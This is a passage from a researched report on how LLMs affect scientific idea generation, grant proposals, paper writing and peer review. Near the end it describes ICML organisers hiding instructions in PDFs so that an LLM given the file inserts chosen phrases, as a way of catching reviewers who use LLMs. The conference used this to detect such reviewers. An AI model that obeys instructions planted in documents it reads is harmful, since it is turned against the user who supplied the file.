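But ideas on different subjects can still follow the same pattern. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) identified four to eight earlier papers that each of 11,683 published papers had probably built on. They gave the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers to nine LLMs and asked for a new idea. Then they sorted the human and LLM ideas into seven types by the reason for the research, such as explaining a contradiction or filling a gap in the evidence.

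Linking separate areas of research motivated between 47% and 64% of each LLM's ideas, compared with 12% of the human ideas. Chen, Zhao and Cohan also calculated the smallest share of each LLM's ideas that would have to change type to match the human pattern. For the closest model, it was 35%.

Part of this gap may come from the test. The models were told to look for gaps across the papers supplied, which encourages ideas that connect them. The human authors had also read far more than eight papers, and their ideas had already held up in experiments and passed peer review. A scientist who asks an LLM for ideas in a similar way will probably still get many proposals to combine existing work.

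LLMs also rarely predict that something will have no effect. Human scientists made such predictions in only 0.8% of the papers that Bao and colleagues studied, and every LLM made them much less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the scientists predicted no effect, none of the models did. Bao and colleagues suggest that the training data may be the cause, because journals publish few negative results and many failed experiments are never reported. Predictions of no effect can stop a field from spending years studying an effect that does not exist.

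### Systems that propose and rank hypotheses

Google's Co-Scientist is designed to improve on a single answer from a chatbot. Its agents propose hypotheses and check them for errors and conflicts with known evidence. The system then ranks those that pass by comparing them in pairs, and sends the best ones back to be revised or combined. After several rounds, the scientist receives a short ranked list.

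The agent in the 2024 Stanford experiment used a tournament to score proposals. An LLM compared two proposals at a time and gave a point to the one it judged better. The next round paired proposals with similar scores, and after five rounds each proposal had between zero and five points.

Ranking is a weak part of these systems because LLMs are poor judges of ideas. When Bao and colleagues asked LLMs which of two hypotheses was more novel, the models agreed with the expert between 53% and 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The task is hard for people too, since reviewers of conference papers agreed with one another only about 61% of the time.

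But LLM judges also favour AI-generated work. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, both AI reviewers scored the AI plans about one point out of five higher than the human plans. The human reviewers showed no such preference. A system that ranks only its own ideas does not compare them with human ones, but an LLM may still rate the system's top choice higher than an expert would.

Laboratory tests are therefore more informative. Gary Peltz at Stanford used Co-Scientist to look for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, the scarring that leads to cirrhosis. Google DeepMind reports that he chose two candidates from his own reading and expertise, and Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs showed a benefit, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked fibrosis and helped the cells regenerate. This is an experimental success, but it involved only five drugs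 and one expert, and many drugs that work in cells fail in patients. Google DeepMind also chose which case to publicise.

In another test, José Penadés of Imperial College London asked Co-Scientist how some bacteria spread antibiotic resistance between species. His team had spent most of a decade finding the answer but had not published it. Within two days, the system returned five explanations, with the team's own listed first. 张 quotes Tiago Costa, a microbiologist, who likened such help to starting a 100-metre race at the 30-metre mark. The remaining work includes the experiments, which Penadés's team had already done. Without them, nobody could have known that the first explanation was right.

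### What a junior scientist gains and loses

Junior scientists do much of a laboratory's reading, so they could save the most time by using AI to search the literature. A student who moves from chemistry to biology can use an LLM to learn unfamiliar terms and find the main disputes in days instead of weeks. She may also be able to develop her own research question earlier, when many students are still working on one their supervisor chose.

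A researcher who wants to pursue an AI-generated hypothesis may have to persuade a supervisor. Bao and colleagues found that scientists with more citations were somewhat less willing to pursue such a hypothesis, even though they rated its novelty, feasibility and probability no lower than others did. They may be prejudiced against AI, or they may be drawing on experience that the ratings did not capture.

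The main risk is that a student who relies on AI summaries does not learn to judge research. Students who read papers closely learn to notice when a sample is too small, when a method doesn't suit the question, or when two groups have quietly disagreed for years. An AI summary may leave out these details. Google DeepMind warns that agents could de-skill new scientists before they have the judgement to use them well, and suggests periods of training without agents, just as mathematics students still prove theorems unaided. This is a prediction rather than a measured effect, but it is notable because the company develops such agents.

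The loss could also affect the rest of the laboratory. The head of the group usually has the expertise to spot a misreported finding but relies on the student to read the original paper. If the student reads only the AI summary, both can miss an error and plan an experiment that takes months based on it.

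## Writing and judging grant proposals with AI

Once a research group has chosen a question, it usually has to win a grant to pay for the work. Many applicants now use LLMs to help write their proposals. Funders have responded with rules on AI and limits on applications, and some are testing whether AI can help judge proposals.

### What AI does at each stage of a proposal

To apply to NIH, the head of the liver laboratory would have to turn her question into a few specific aims, summarise what other groups have found, describe the experiments, justify the budget and fit everything into a strict page limit. An LLM assistant can help with each task. For example, it can suggest ways to narrow an aim, draft the background from papers she supplies, propose a fallback in case an experiment fails, and shorten the text. Before she submits, it can compare the draft with the funder's criteria and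 list objections a reviewer might raise. The early evidence that her protein matters still has to come from experiments.

*Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?*, from the Research on Research Institute, describes AI agents that use a scientist's publications, the funder's criteria and earlier winning proposals to generate ideas and even full applications. Because these agents draw on proposals that were already funded, what they write may well resemble earlier applications.

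### Why cheaper writing means more applications

A proposal is worth writing if the chance of winning, multiplied by the value of the grant, exceeds the value of the time spent applying. Suppose a scientist would work up to 1,000 hours for a guaranteed grant, and a proposal takes her 150 hours. She should apply only if her chance of winning is above 15%. If AI cuts the writing to 50 hours, the threshold falls to 5%, so she can submit ideas she would once have dropped.

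Funders' budgets do not grow with the number of applications. If a funder receives 50% more applications and awards the same number of grants, a success rate of 20% falls to about 13%. If a proposal takes 50 hours, applying is still worthwhile at those odds. Scientists may even apply more often to make up for the extra rejections.

Application numbers have risen steeply. Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026) reports data from the Research on Research Institute (RoRI) on 12 funders, which received 57% more applications on average in 2025 than in 2022. Applications for the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships, which support early-career researchers, rose by 142%. The share of applications judged too poor for further consideration fell from 20% in 2018 to 5% in 2025.

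Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, who led the analysis, caution that nobody can yet tell how much of this is due to AI. Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI* reports that applications to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public funder, rose by more than 80% over a seven-year period that began well before ChatGPT. The number of grants halved over the same period, which gave scientists another reason to apply more often. NIH has more direct evidence of AI's role. It said in July 2025 that AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 different applications in a single round, although few investigators averaged more than six a year.

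### A study of winning and losing proposals

Funders and universities normally keep unsuccessful proposals confidential, so most researchers can study only successful ones. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, obtained both kinds from two large American research universities. They analysed about 4,100 submissions to NIH and 1,600 to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most fields outside medicine. They also analysed the public abstracts of 131,000 grants the two agencies awarded. All had start dates from 2021 to 2025.

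Qian and colleagues estimated the LLM share of each abstract with the mixture method, using 2021 abstracts rewritten by GPT-3.5 as the reference for AI text. The share was stable until late 2022 and rose sharply from 2023, more at NSF than at NIH. Abstracts fell into two groups, one with a share near zero and the other with a share of around 10% to 15%, which is one or two sentences in an abstract of ten. A high share in this study therefore does not mean that an LLM wrote the proposal, and the abstract may not be typical of the rest of the proposal.

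#### Measuring how distinctive a proposal is

Semantic distinctiveness is a measure of how far a proposal lies from what the same agency funded the year before. A model called SPECTER2, which other researchers had built for scientific texts, turns each abstract into an embedding. The distance between two embeddings depends on the angle between them:

distance = 1 − cosine of the angle

Two embeddings that point the same way have a distance of 0, and two at right angles have a distance of 1. For each abstract, Qian and colleagues calculated the average distance to all the abstracts the agency had funded in the previous year.

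An average of 0.2 means little by itself, so they ranked each abstract against others from the same agency and year. An abstract at the 60th percentile is more distinctive than 60% of that group. The measure captures how unusual a proposal's subject is for that agency, not how original the proposal is. A dull project would score high if NIH rarely funds its field, and a brilliant new approach to breast cancer might score low.

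#### Comparing scientists with themselves

Scientists who use LLMs may differ from those who do not in ability, field or native language, any of which could affect their success. To deal with this selection effect, Qian and colleagues used investigator fixed effects, which compare each scientist's proposals only with that scientist's other proposals. Their model has this form:

outcome = β × LLM share + δ × log(funding) + year + field + investigator

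The outcome is distinctiveness, success or the number of papers, and β measures how that outcome is associated with the LLM share. Suppose one scientist wins 40% of the grants she applies for and another wins 10%. The investigator term accounts for that difference, so β depends on whether each scientist does better than usual when her LLM share is higher than usual. The other terms adjust for year, field and the amount of money.

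Comparing proposals from the same scientist controls for everything about that scientist that stays the same, such as reputation or a lasting preference for safe topics. It cannot control for things that differ from one proposal to the next, such as a new collaborator or stronger early evidence. It also depends on scientists who appear at least twice, who made up about 60% of investigators in the NIH submissions but only about 21% in the public NIH awards.

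### What the study found

*PNAS* published the study on 11 August 2026, with the same headline figures as the earlier preprint. The table compares a grant at the 25th percentile of LLM share with one at the 75th.

| Change with a higher LLM share | NIH | NSF |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness of awards | about 4 percentile points lower | about 5 percentile points lower |
| Chance of winning a grant | about 4 percentage points higher | no significant difference |
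| Papers in the first one to two years | about 5% more | no significant difference |
| Papers among the 5% most cited | no significant difference | no significant difference |

The fall in distinctiveness is small for any one grant, roughly from the 50th percentile to the 45th or 46th. It also appeared in the confidential submissions, so scientists were proposing less distinctive projects before reviewers chose among them.

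An increase of four percentage points matters more when the success rate is low. NIH's success rate was about 20% in recent years and about 13% in fiscal year 2025, according to *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes* (DrugMonkey, 2026), a post on a biomedical researcher's blog. A rise from 20% to 24% increases an applicant's chance by a fifth, and a rise from 13% to 17% increases it by nearly a third. The one-fifth estimate is the better guide, because NIH decided on most of the proposals in the study before the rate fell. Both estimates are approximate, since success rates at the two universities may differ from the national average.

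The table shows no effect at NSF, but the study could easily have missed a modest advantage because it had fewer than half as many submissions to NSF as to NIH. The difference between the agencies may also be real. In Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants*, Qian speculates that NIH's reviewers more strongly reward incremental projects that are sure to produce several papers, and that LLMs help proposals fit this pattern. Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding* (2026) adds that NIH's preference for strong preliminary results could contribute.

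The agencies' different mix of subjects does not seem to explain the contrast. Among biomedical grants alone, a higher LLM share was associated with more papers at NIH, fewer at NSF, and no clear change at the Department of Defense. But this check used only awarded grants, so it cannot explain why NIH applicants with a higher LLM share won more often.

Qian and colleagues suggest that LLMs make it easier to write about research but do little to speed up experiments, which would explain why the 5 percent gain in papers is far smaller than the increases other researchers have found in preprints. The Northwestern Innovation Institute, where the team works, emphasises that the extra papers were not breakthroughs. It is too early to be sure of that, because a grant's output usually peaks two to four years after the grant starts, and the newest papers had had only months to collect citations. In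 the comparison of biomedical grants, the estimate for highly cited papers at NIH was positive.

### Other explanations for the results

Qian and colleagues describe their results as correlations. The lower distinctiveness might reflect only wording, if LLMs make different ideas sound alike. To test this, the researchers measured the distinctiveness of the 2021 abstracts before and after GPT-3.5 rewrote them, changing the style but keeping the content. Average distinctiveness barely changed, so later proposals with a higher LLM share probably differed in content as well as style.

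Better prose could still explain the success at NIH, because the rewriting test did not involve reviewers. Abstracts with a higher LLM share were harder to read, according to a standard formula based on word and sentence length, but they may have sounded more impressive. LLMs favour words such as "crucial" and "pivotal", and earlier research had linked promotional language to winning grants. Qian and colleagues got almost the same LLM shares after removing 139 promotional words from the calculation, so such words did not distort the measure of AI use. They may still have influenced reviewers.

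Safer ideas could explain both the lower distinctiveness and the higher success if NIH's reviewers prefer projects like those the agency already funds. To confirm this, researchers would need to show that less distinctive proposals win more often at NIH regardless of their LLM share. Proposals at NSF also became less distinctive but had no detectable gain in success. The safer ideas may not be due to AI. A scientist may use an LLM more for a conventional project, because the model's training data includes many like it, and write the proposal for an unusual one herself. Scientists did not move further from their own earlier proposals when their LLM share was higher, so they were not using AI to enter new fields.

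Differences in effort are the hardest to rule out. A scientist may work hardest on the proposal that matters most to her and use every available tool, including an LLM. Or she may use an LLM to answer reviewers' criticisms when she resubmits a proposal that was nearly funded. Experience could also make AI look more useful than it is if some scientists, perhaps mostly junior ones, became better at writing proposals as LLM use rose. The year term would remove only the improvement that all scientists shared. Scientists who rely on an LLM when they are short of time would have the opposite effect.

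The results could also depend on GPT-3.5, which was already an old model by 2025. Qian and colleagues repeated the analysis with benchmarks from Claude, Gemini and Llama. The new estimates of LLM share correlated strongly with the originals, and most results held, but the link between LLM share and distinctiveness was no longer significant with the Gemini benchmark. The researchers think this is because ChatGPT was by far the most popular LLM among scientists in 2023, and the Gemini model in the analysis came later. That is plausible, but the finding on distinctiveness is still less secure than its appearance in all four datasets suggests. A trial that gave AI help to randomly chosen applicants could settle most of these questions.

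### Funders' rules on AI

Under notice NOT-OD-25-132, issued on 17 July 2025, NIH will not treat an application as the applicant's original ideas if AI "substantially developed" it or any section of it (Norton, 2025). The rule applies to applications due on or after 25 September 2025 and still allows AI to help with limited parts of the work. If NIH detects AI use after making an award, it may refer the case for a misconduct investigation and take enforcement action at the same time, according to the University of Rochester.

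The wording leaves many cases unclear, such as that of a scientist who dictates her ideas and has an LLM turn them into paragraphs. Universities still ask applicants to vouch for the whole text. UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications* requires the principal investigator to certify that AI did not substantially develop the application or any section. Junior scientists often draft some sections, so the principal investigator may have to vouch for text that someone else wrote.

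The same notice limits each principal investigator to six applications per calendar year. Ohio State University explains that new applications, renewals, resubmissions and revisions count toward the limit, while training and conference grants do not. The limit is easier to enforce than the rule on AI because NIH only has to count each investigator's applications.

NSF has a lighter rule. Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) reports that the agency encourages applicants to disclose how they used generative AI but does not require it. NSF also holds applicants responsible for accuracy and originality. Qian and colleagues include an example of such a disclosure in their own paper, where they state that they used GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 to improve its language and readability and that they take full responsibility for its content.

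European funders have also generally allowed AI. In a December 2023 statement, the European Research Council, the EU's main funder of basic research, accepted that applicants use AI to brainstorm, search the literature, translate and summarise, but held them fully responsible for the result. In Britain, a joint statement by UKRI, the Wellcome Trust and other funders permits AI in applications if applicants declare it, according to AcademicJobs' *The Growing Tide of AI in UK Grant Proposals*. If UKRI upholds an allegation of misconduct involving generative AI, it can reject an application, end a grant, or bar a scientist from applying again, even indefinitely.

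Word processors and design software now include AI features. Funders who met through DORA, an organisation that campaigns for better ways of assessing research, said this makes it harder to define what AI use applicants should disclose (DORA, 2026). A scientist who accepts a suggested sentence in Microsoft Word may not think of it as using AI.

Rees considers bans unenforceable, and says in Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded* that detectors produce a huge number of false positives. His claim is too broad, since Pangram very rarely flags human-written abstracts. But Pangram misses many abstracts rewritten by AI, so a ban would catch some users and let many others through. Detectors also can't determine whose idea a proposal contains, which is what NIH's rule is meant to protect.

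### AI as a judge of proposals

NIH also bars its reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques, according to thesify, a company that sells writing software. Proposals contain unpublished ideas, and a reviewer who pastes a proposal into a public chatbot discloses those ideas to the company that runs it. The British funders' joint statement also rules out generative AI in peer review.

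Funders themselves are more interested in using AI, because they need to process more applications with the same pool of reviewers. The largest published test is Yusuf's *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026). Six open-weight LLMs, which anyone can download and run privately, scored 2,267 recent applications to two British research councils, one for social science and one for engineering and physical sciences. Yusuf then compared the models' rankings with those of the original reviewers and panel members. A rank correlation of 1 means two judges put the proposals in the same order, and 0 means their rankings are unrelated.

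The best model, Gemma 3 27B, had an average correlation of 0.19 with individual reviewers, compared with 0.24 between two human reviewers. It therefore predicted a reviewer's ranking almost as well as another reviewer did, largely because reviewers agree so little. Panel members, who make the final recommendations, agreed with one another more (0.38), and the model's correlation with them was lower (0.14). All six models are small by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may do better. The test also measures agreement with experts, who may have picked the wrong projects.

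Yusuf suggests that LLMs could replace one reviewer or help identify the weakest proposals for early rejection. Early rejection is risky because Gemma's scores had a correlation of only 0.26 with the reviewers' average score. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, rejecting the half that Gemma scored lowest would discard nearly a third of the proposals that reviewers would have placed in the top tenth.

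An academic network distributing UKRI money for cybersecurity research has already used an AI tool to reject half of the proposals in a competition before any person had read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). Applicants and other academics were dismayed. The tool may be more accurate than Gemma, but rejected applicants have no human review to help them learn what was wrong.

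UKRI is more cautious in its own plans, which it began introducing in October 2026. It will first run AI on past applications and compare the results with human decisions. It is also testing early rejection by staff, adding interviews for higher-risk awards, and expanding distributed peer review, in which applicants to the same competition review one another's proposals, so the number of reviewers grows with the number of applications. Open University's *KMi nets £106k UKRI grant* describes a separate UKRI-funded project in which researchers are testing AI as a filter for weak proposals, a third reviewer, a summariser of other reviews, and a set of specialists that each score one criterion.

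### What this means for first-time applicants

An LLM can give first-time applicants some of the editing and criticism that others get from experienced colleagues or a university grants office. This could most help applicants at institutions with little such support and those who write in a second language. Qian and colleagues' results cannot confirm this, because someone who has submitted only one proposal has no other to compare it with.

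Any advantage will also shrink as more applicants use AI. If everyone's proposal improves equally, the same number of people win. Applicants who write without AI fall behind those who use it. More applications also lower everyone's odds. If the number of Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships had stayed the same while applications rose by 142%, an applicant's average chance would have fallen by almost 60%.

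NIH's limit of six applications a year should rarely affect a scientist seeking her first grant. Limits on resubmission could hurt her more, because reviewers' comments on a failed proposal are one of the main ways to learn what a funder wants. Times Higher Education's *Beware ‘one strike and you’re out’ submission rule, UKRI warned* reports concern that such limits could damage research careers. One British research council was then funding only 9% of standard applications.

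The largest risk is that funders may respond to a flood of well-written proposals by favoring applicants with long research records. Rees and Wilsdon recommend that funders give less weight to the written proposal and more to the applicant, the team and their earlier research, with AI comparing candidates' publications, collaborations and careers. This would make polished writing less useful, but it would put first-time applicants at a disadvantage because they have the shortest records. Funders could reduce the harm by comparing applicants only with others at the same career stage.

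Funders already favour applicants who have the means to start at once. In *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, Trattner and LaRosa (2026) compare two proposals to study AI news systems. One is for a language with few speakers, for which no dataset exists. The other is for a popular English-language system, and the applicant already has data and early results. A panel could reasonably call the second more feasible, but if panels always choose this way, the language with few speakers remains poorly studied. New scientists are often in the first applicant's position. AI can help them describe a good question, but someone still has to pay for the early work that would make the proposal competitive.

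## Writing and reviewing papers when text is cheap

LLMs have made it much faster to write up finished experiments. They have also made it harder for reviewers to tell careful work from careless work, because both now read well.

### How much more scientists write with LLMs

Much of the evidence comes from a study by Kusumegi and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025. They collected 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on three servers: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences and law).

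The researchers followed 168,553 authors from January 2022 to July 2024 to find out whether output rises with LLM use. They used word frequencies to estimate the LLM share of each abstract, and counted an author as an adopter after the first abstract whose share passed a threshold. They compared the change in each adopter's monthly preprints after that date with the change among similar authors who showed no sign of LLM use. They left out the main branches of AI research, which were growing quickly anyway.

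Suppose adopters went from 2 preprints a year to 3, while similar non-adopters went from 2 to 2.2. Adopters' output rose by 50% and non-adopters' by 10%, so the rise linked to adoption is 1.5 ÷ 1.1 − 1, or about 36%, which is also the size of the rise on arXiv.

| Rise in preprints after adoption | arXiv | bioRxiv | SSRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| All authors | 36.2% | 52.9% | 59.8% |
| East Asian names | 43.0% | 70.9% | 70.1% |
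| Asian names, institution in Asia | 37.7% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| Caucasian names | 25.7% | 41.5% | 46.5% |
| Caucasian names, institution in an English-speaking country | 23.7% | 40.0% | 46.2% |

The pattern is consistent with LLMs helping most the scientists who find writing in English hardest. But names are only a rough guide to native language, since a scientist with a Chinese name may have grown up in Boston. If language were the whole explanation, scientists with Asian names should also gain clearly more in Asia than in English-speaking countries, but that difference was statistically significant only on bioRxiv.

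### What the date of adoption leaves uncertain

Scientists are counted as adopters from the date of their first abstract in which LLM use is detected. A scientist who has used ChatGPT for code since early 2023 but first uses it to edit an abstract in 2024 counts as a 2024 adopter. One who thoroughly rewrites the LLM's sentences may never be counted as an adopter.

Detection also depends on output, which the study measures. Scientists can be counted as adopters only if they post a preprint, so those who post more have more chances to be flagged. If a detector wrongly flagged 5% of human-written abstracts, it would flag at least one abstract for about 10% of authors with two preprints and 40% of authors with ten. A scientist who never used an LLM could therefore be counted as an adopter just as her output rose.

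Real users present a similar problem. Someone with three finished studies waiting to be written up may start using an LLM to clear the backlog, but would have posted more papers that year anyway. As in the study of grant proposals, comparing each author with herself does not remove such temporary differences.

Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot establish causation. Output still rose when they tried other detectors and thresholds, but the size of the rise changed, so the rise itself is more certain than any of the percentages. The data end before reasoning models and capable agents arrived. They also count preprints rather than discoveries, and a group that finds writing easy can split the same results into more papers.

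### What LLM users read and cite

The study's evidence on reading comes from 246 million views and downloads of arXiv papers, so it does not depend on detecting AI text. In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot based on GPT-4 to its search engine, Bing. Kusumegi and colleagues compared readers who arrived from Bing with readers who arrived from Google, before and after the change. Bing's users began to open books at a 26.3% higher rate, and the papers they opened were about two months newer and had fewer citations. Some readers who arrived from Bing had not used the chatbot, so its effect on those who had may have been larger.

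Citations moved the same way. After adopting LLMs, authors cited 11.9% more books, and their references were about four and a half months newer and had about 2% fewer citations. These shifts are modest, but they are evidence against the common worry that LLMs send everyone to the same famous papers.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild*, by several of the same researchers, finds the opposite for authors who leave invented references in their papers. Real scientists named in those invented references have on average published 68.8% more papers than scientists named in comparable real references. The genuine references in the same papers also favour prominent scientists. One likely reason for the difference is that these authors let the LLM choose much of the reference list, while most LLM users still choose for themselves. The measures also differ, since a famous scientist's latest paper may have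 few citations.

### Why good writing used to be a signal

Editors and reviewers have never had time to check everything in a paper, so they have partly relied on how well it was written. Clear, precise writing took many hours and was easier for someone who understood the results, so it was some evidence of both effort and ability. But relying on it was always unfair to scientists who wrote in a second language.

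Suppose a journal receives 100 manuscripts, of which 30 report strong research. Polishing a strong manuscript takes 40 hours, and polishing a weak one takes 120 because its author has to write around the gaps in the research. If the better chance of acceptance is worth 80 hours of work, only the strong manuscripts are worth polishing. Real authors are less predictable, so suppose that 24 of the 30 strong manuscripts and 14 of the 70 weak ones are polished. A polished manuscript then has a 63% chance (24 in 38) of being strong, compared with 30% for a manuscript picked at random.

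Now an LLM cuts the polishing to five hours for everyone. All 100 authors do it, so a polished manuscript is strong 30% of the time, the same as one picked at random. If easier writing also doubles the number of weak manuscripts to 140, the figure falls to 18% (30 in 170). The authors are as able as before and there are still 30 strong papers, but the editor can no longer use polish to find them, and in the second case she has 70 more manuscripts to sort through.

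Kusumegi and colleagues looked for this change in preprints posted since 2023. They measured the writing's complexity with a readability formula and checked whether each preprint had reached a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among preprints with no sign of LLM use, but with a lower chance among those written with LLM help.

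Many of these preprints had been out for only months, leaving little time for publication, and complex writing is not necessarily good writing. But the reversal also appeared with other measures, including promotional language, and in 28,000 reviews of the 7,243 papers submitted to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. The ICLR analysis measured merit by reviewers' scores instead of publication, so the time since posting did not matter.

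The ease of polishing text with an LLM explains why the signal would disappear, but not why it would reverse. Complex prose may now indicate how much of the writing an author left to the model. A scientist with solid results who asks for light corrections keeps her own plain sentences, while one with thin results may let the LLM elaborate.

### Who loses when reviewers rely on reputation

An editor who can no longer judge a manuscript by its writing may look at the authors' names instead. Suppose 30 of the 170 manuscripts are strong, and well-known groups wrote 20 of the 170, including 10 of the strong ones. If the editor reads only those 20, her chance of picking a strong paper rises from 18% to 50%, but she turns away 20 of the 30 strong papers.

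Those 20 come from scientists without an established reputation, such as junior scientists publishing without a famous supervisor and researchers at little-known universities. Many of these scientists also gained most from an LLM's help with English. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that going back to judging papers by their authors' reputations could cancel that gain, although they did not measure whether this has happened. Some conferences offer some protection by hiding authors' names from reviewers, but readers of preprints still see the names.

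### More papers for the same reviewers

arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, twice as many as in September 2024, as Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, announced for the server. The previous doubling had taken eight years. The month's submissions produced almost 9,000 requests for help from staff and volunteer moderators, who check that a paper is suitable but do not peer review it. AI tools are only part of the cause. Avasthi (2026), a critic of arXiv's response, notes that submissions in its AI category grew more than sixfold over the same two years, so the growth of AI as a research subject also matters.

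Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, where every paper needs several reviews within a few weeks. Submissions to the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026 (Kim, Deng and colleagues, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, 2026). The 2026 conference needed 17,886 reviewers, who wrote about five reviews each. Many of them were authors who had to review other papers in return for submitting their own.

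Reviewers under this pressure also turn to LLMs. The company behind the AI-text detector Pangram estimated that about 21% of the official reviews at ICLR 2026 were written entirely by AI (*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, 2026).

### A randomised trial of AI in peer review

ICML tested whether its rules on reviewers' use of LLMs affect acceptance rates and reviews. One rule banned LLMs entirely, while the other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish a review, but not to judge the paper. The organisers randomly assigned a tenth of the papers whose authors accepted LLM use to the ban. They accepted 27.0% of these papers and 26.5% of the rest, a difference well within chance. Reviews were about 7% longer where LLMs were allowed.

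The trial is weaker evidence about the effects of LLMs than these results suggest, because many reviewers ignored the ban. Kim and colleagues ran a sample of reviews through Pangram. Among reviewers randomly assigned to a rule, Pangram classed 48.2% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35.4% under the looser rule. If those figures are right, the ban changed how people wrote only about 13 reviews in 100. Even if LLM use shifted a review's score by half a point on the six-point scale, the two groups' average scores would differ by only about 0.06 points, too little for the trial to detect.

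In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of respondents under the ban admitted using an LLM, and 36.5% of those under the looser rule admitted using one in a way it did not allow. They often blamed their workload or said they were unsure what was allowed. The survey excluded reviewers the organisers had already caught, and fewer than one in ten of those invited replied, so the true rates could be quite different.

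To catch violators, the organisers hid instructions in each PDF covered by the ban, so that an LLM given the file would insert two randomly chosen phrases in its output. This method identified 398 of the authors who were required to serve as reviewers, and the conference rejected 497 of their own papers without review. It flagged only about 1.5% of the reviews covered by the ban, because it could not detect reviewers who pasted in only part of the text or asked for help with wording.

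Some organisers prefer to use AI openly. The 2026 conference of AAAI, an association for AI research, gave submissions an AI review alongside at least two human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) calls this the first full-scale live trial of its kind at a major conference. Participants liked the technical comments in the AI reviews but did not consider the reviews a replacement for human ones, according to *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026). The same paper cites a survey in which 56% of ICLR 2025 reviewers opposed official AI reviews.

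Human reviewers often miss errors. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews mentioned a flaw that researchers had planted, while GPT-4 could find some such flaws. An LLM could therefore be a useful extra check for errors, even if it judges a paper's importance poorly.

### Invented references get past the checks

Moderators and reviewers miss even invented references, which are easy to check. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* estimates that 78.8% of the non-existent references submitted to arXiv get through moderation. Its researchers also checked the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references, and 85.3% of the invented references were still there. Sakai and colleagues identified conference papers with invented references, more than 100 of which had passed review for the main proceedings of EMNLP 2025 or their companion volume.

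Most papers with invented references contain only a few among many real ones. Such a paper may report sound research by authors who did not check their references, so rejecting every paper with an invented reference would also reject some good work.

### New rules at arXiv and elsewhere

arXiv still allows authors to use AI, but it has tightened its rules four times since autumn 2025. It began by requiring computer scientists to get review articles and opinion papers through peer review before posting them. arXiv's explanation, as 404 Media reported, was that LLMs had made papers without new results fast and easy to write. Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, tested that reasoning. AI-written text was indeed more common in review articles, but there were almost six times as many AI-written papers of other kinds, which the rule does not touch. It could also cut submissions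 on computing and society by half.

In January 2026 arXiv began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field, Library Learning Space (2026) reports. Before that, a university email address was enough for a first submission. A student with a well-connected supervisor can get an endorsement easily, but a scientist at a small university may not know anyone to ask.

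By July arXiv was suspending authors for a year if a paper contained clear proof that nobody had checked an LLM's output, such as invented references or a leftover LLM instruction to fill in real numbers. ArXiv's scientific director told CERN Courier (2026) that, after the suspension, some authors may have to get about three papers through peer review elsewhere before arXiv lifts the restrictions.

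Since 1 October, arXiv has allowed each person to submit at most two papers a month. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. It applies only to the person who submits the paper, so telescoper (2026), an astronomy blog, predicts that large collaborations will get around it by taking turns to submit. Avasthi objects that the number of volunteer moderators now determines how much science enters the record. She argues that researchers with AI and automated laboratories can do real work faster than the limit allows. Rejected papers count towards the limit, so a paper rejected by mistake still uses up one of the submitter's two submissions for the month.

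SocArXiv, a smaller server for the social sciences, went further and turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025 to relieve its moderators, according to its director, Cohen (2026). It then issued an AI policy. Journals have relied mainly on asking authors to declare AI use, which almost none do. A few journals have also used AI themselves. Kim and colleagues mention *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, which has used LLMs to look for flaws in submissions.

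### Fairer access against a heavier load

Scientists who aren't native English speakers face a disadvantage unrelated to the quality of their research, and an LLM can remove it. They no longer have to pay an editor or rely on a colleague who is a native speaker, and they can spend the time on experiments. Reviewers also benefit when they no longer have to decipher a badly translated method.

Each extra paper makes work for other scientists. If a journal asks for three reviews of each paper and an author submits three papers a year instead of two, her colleagues have to write nine reviews instead of six. A paper that contains little takes them as long to review as one that contains a discovery.

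A ban on AI writing would reduce the reviewing load, but it would hurt the scientists who benefit most from writing with AI, and journals could not enforce it fairly with current detectors. Rules aimed at volume and carelessness do these scientists less harm, because few people write more than 24 papers a year and anyone can check a reference list, however good their English is. Requiring authors to review in proportion to what they submit also returns some of the work to those who create it.

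Endorsement is harder to justify on these grounds, although newcomers do make more of the errors it is meant to reduce. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* found that senior authors whose arXiv papers contained invented references had published 62.1% fewer papers by 2022 than senior authors on comparable papers. About a third of the first group had published nothing before. But most newcomers do nothing wrong, and checking their references would stop fewer honest ones than requiring them to know someone who can endorse them.

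### What a publication count still tells a committee

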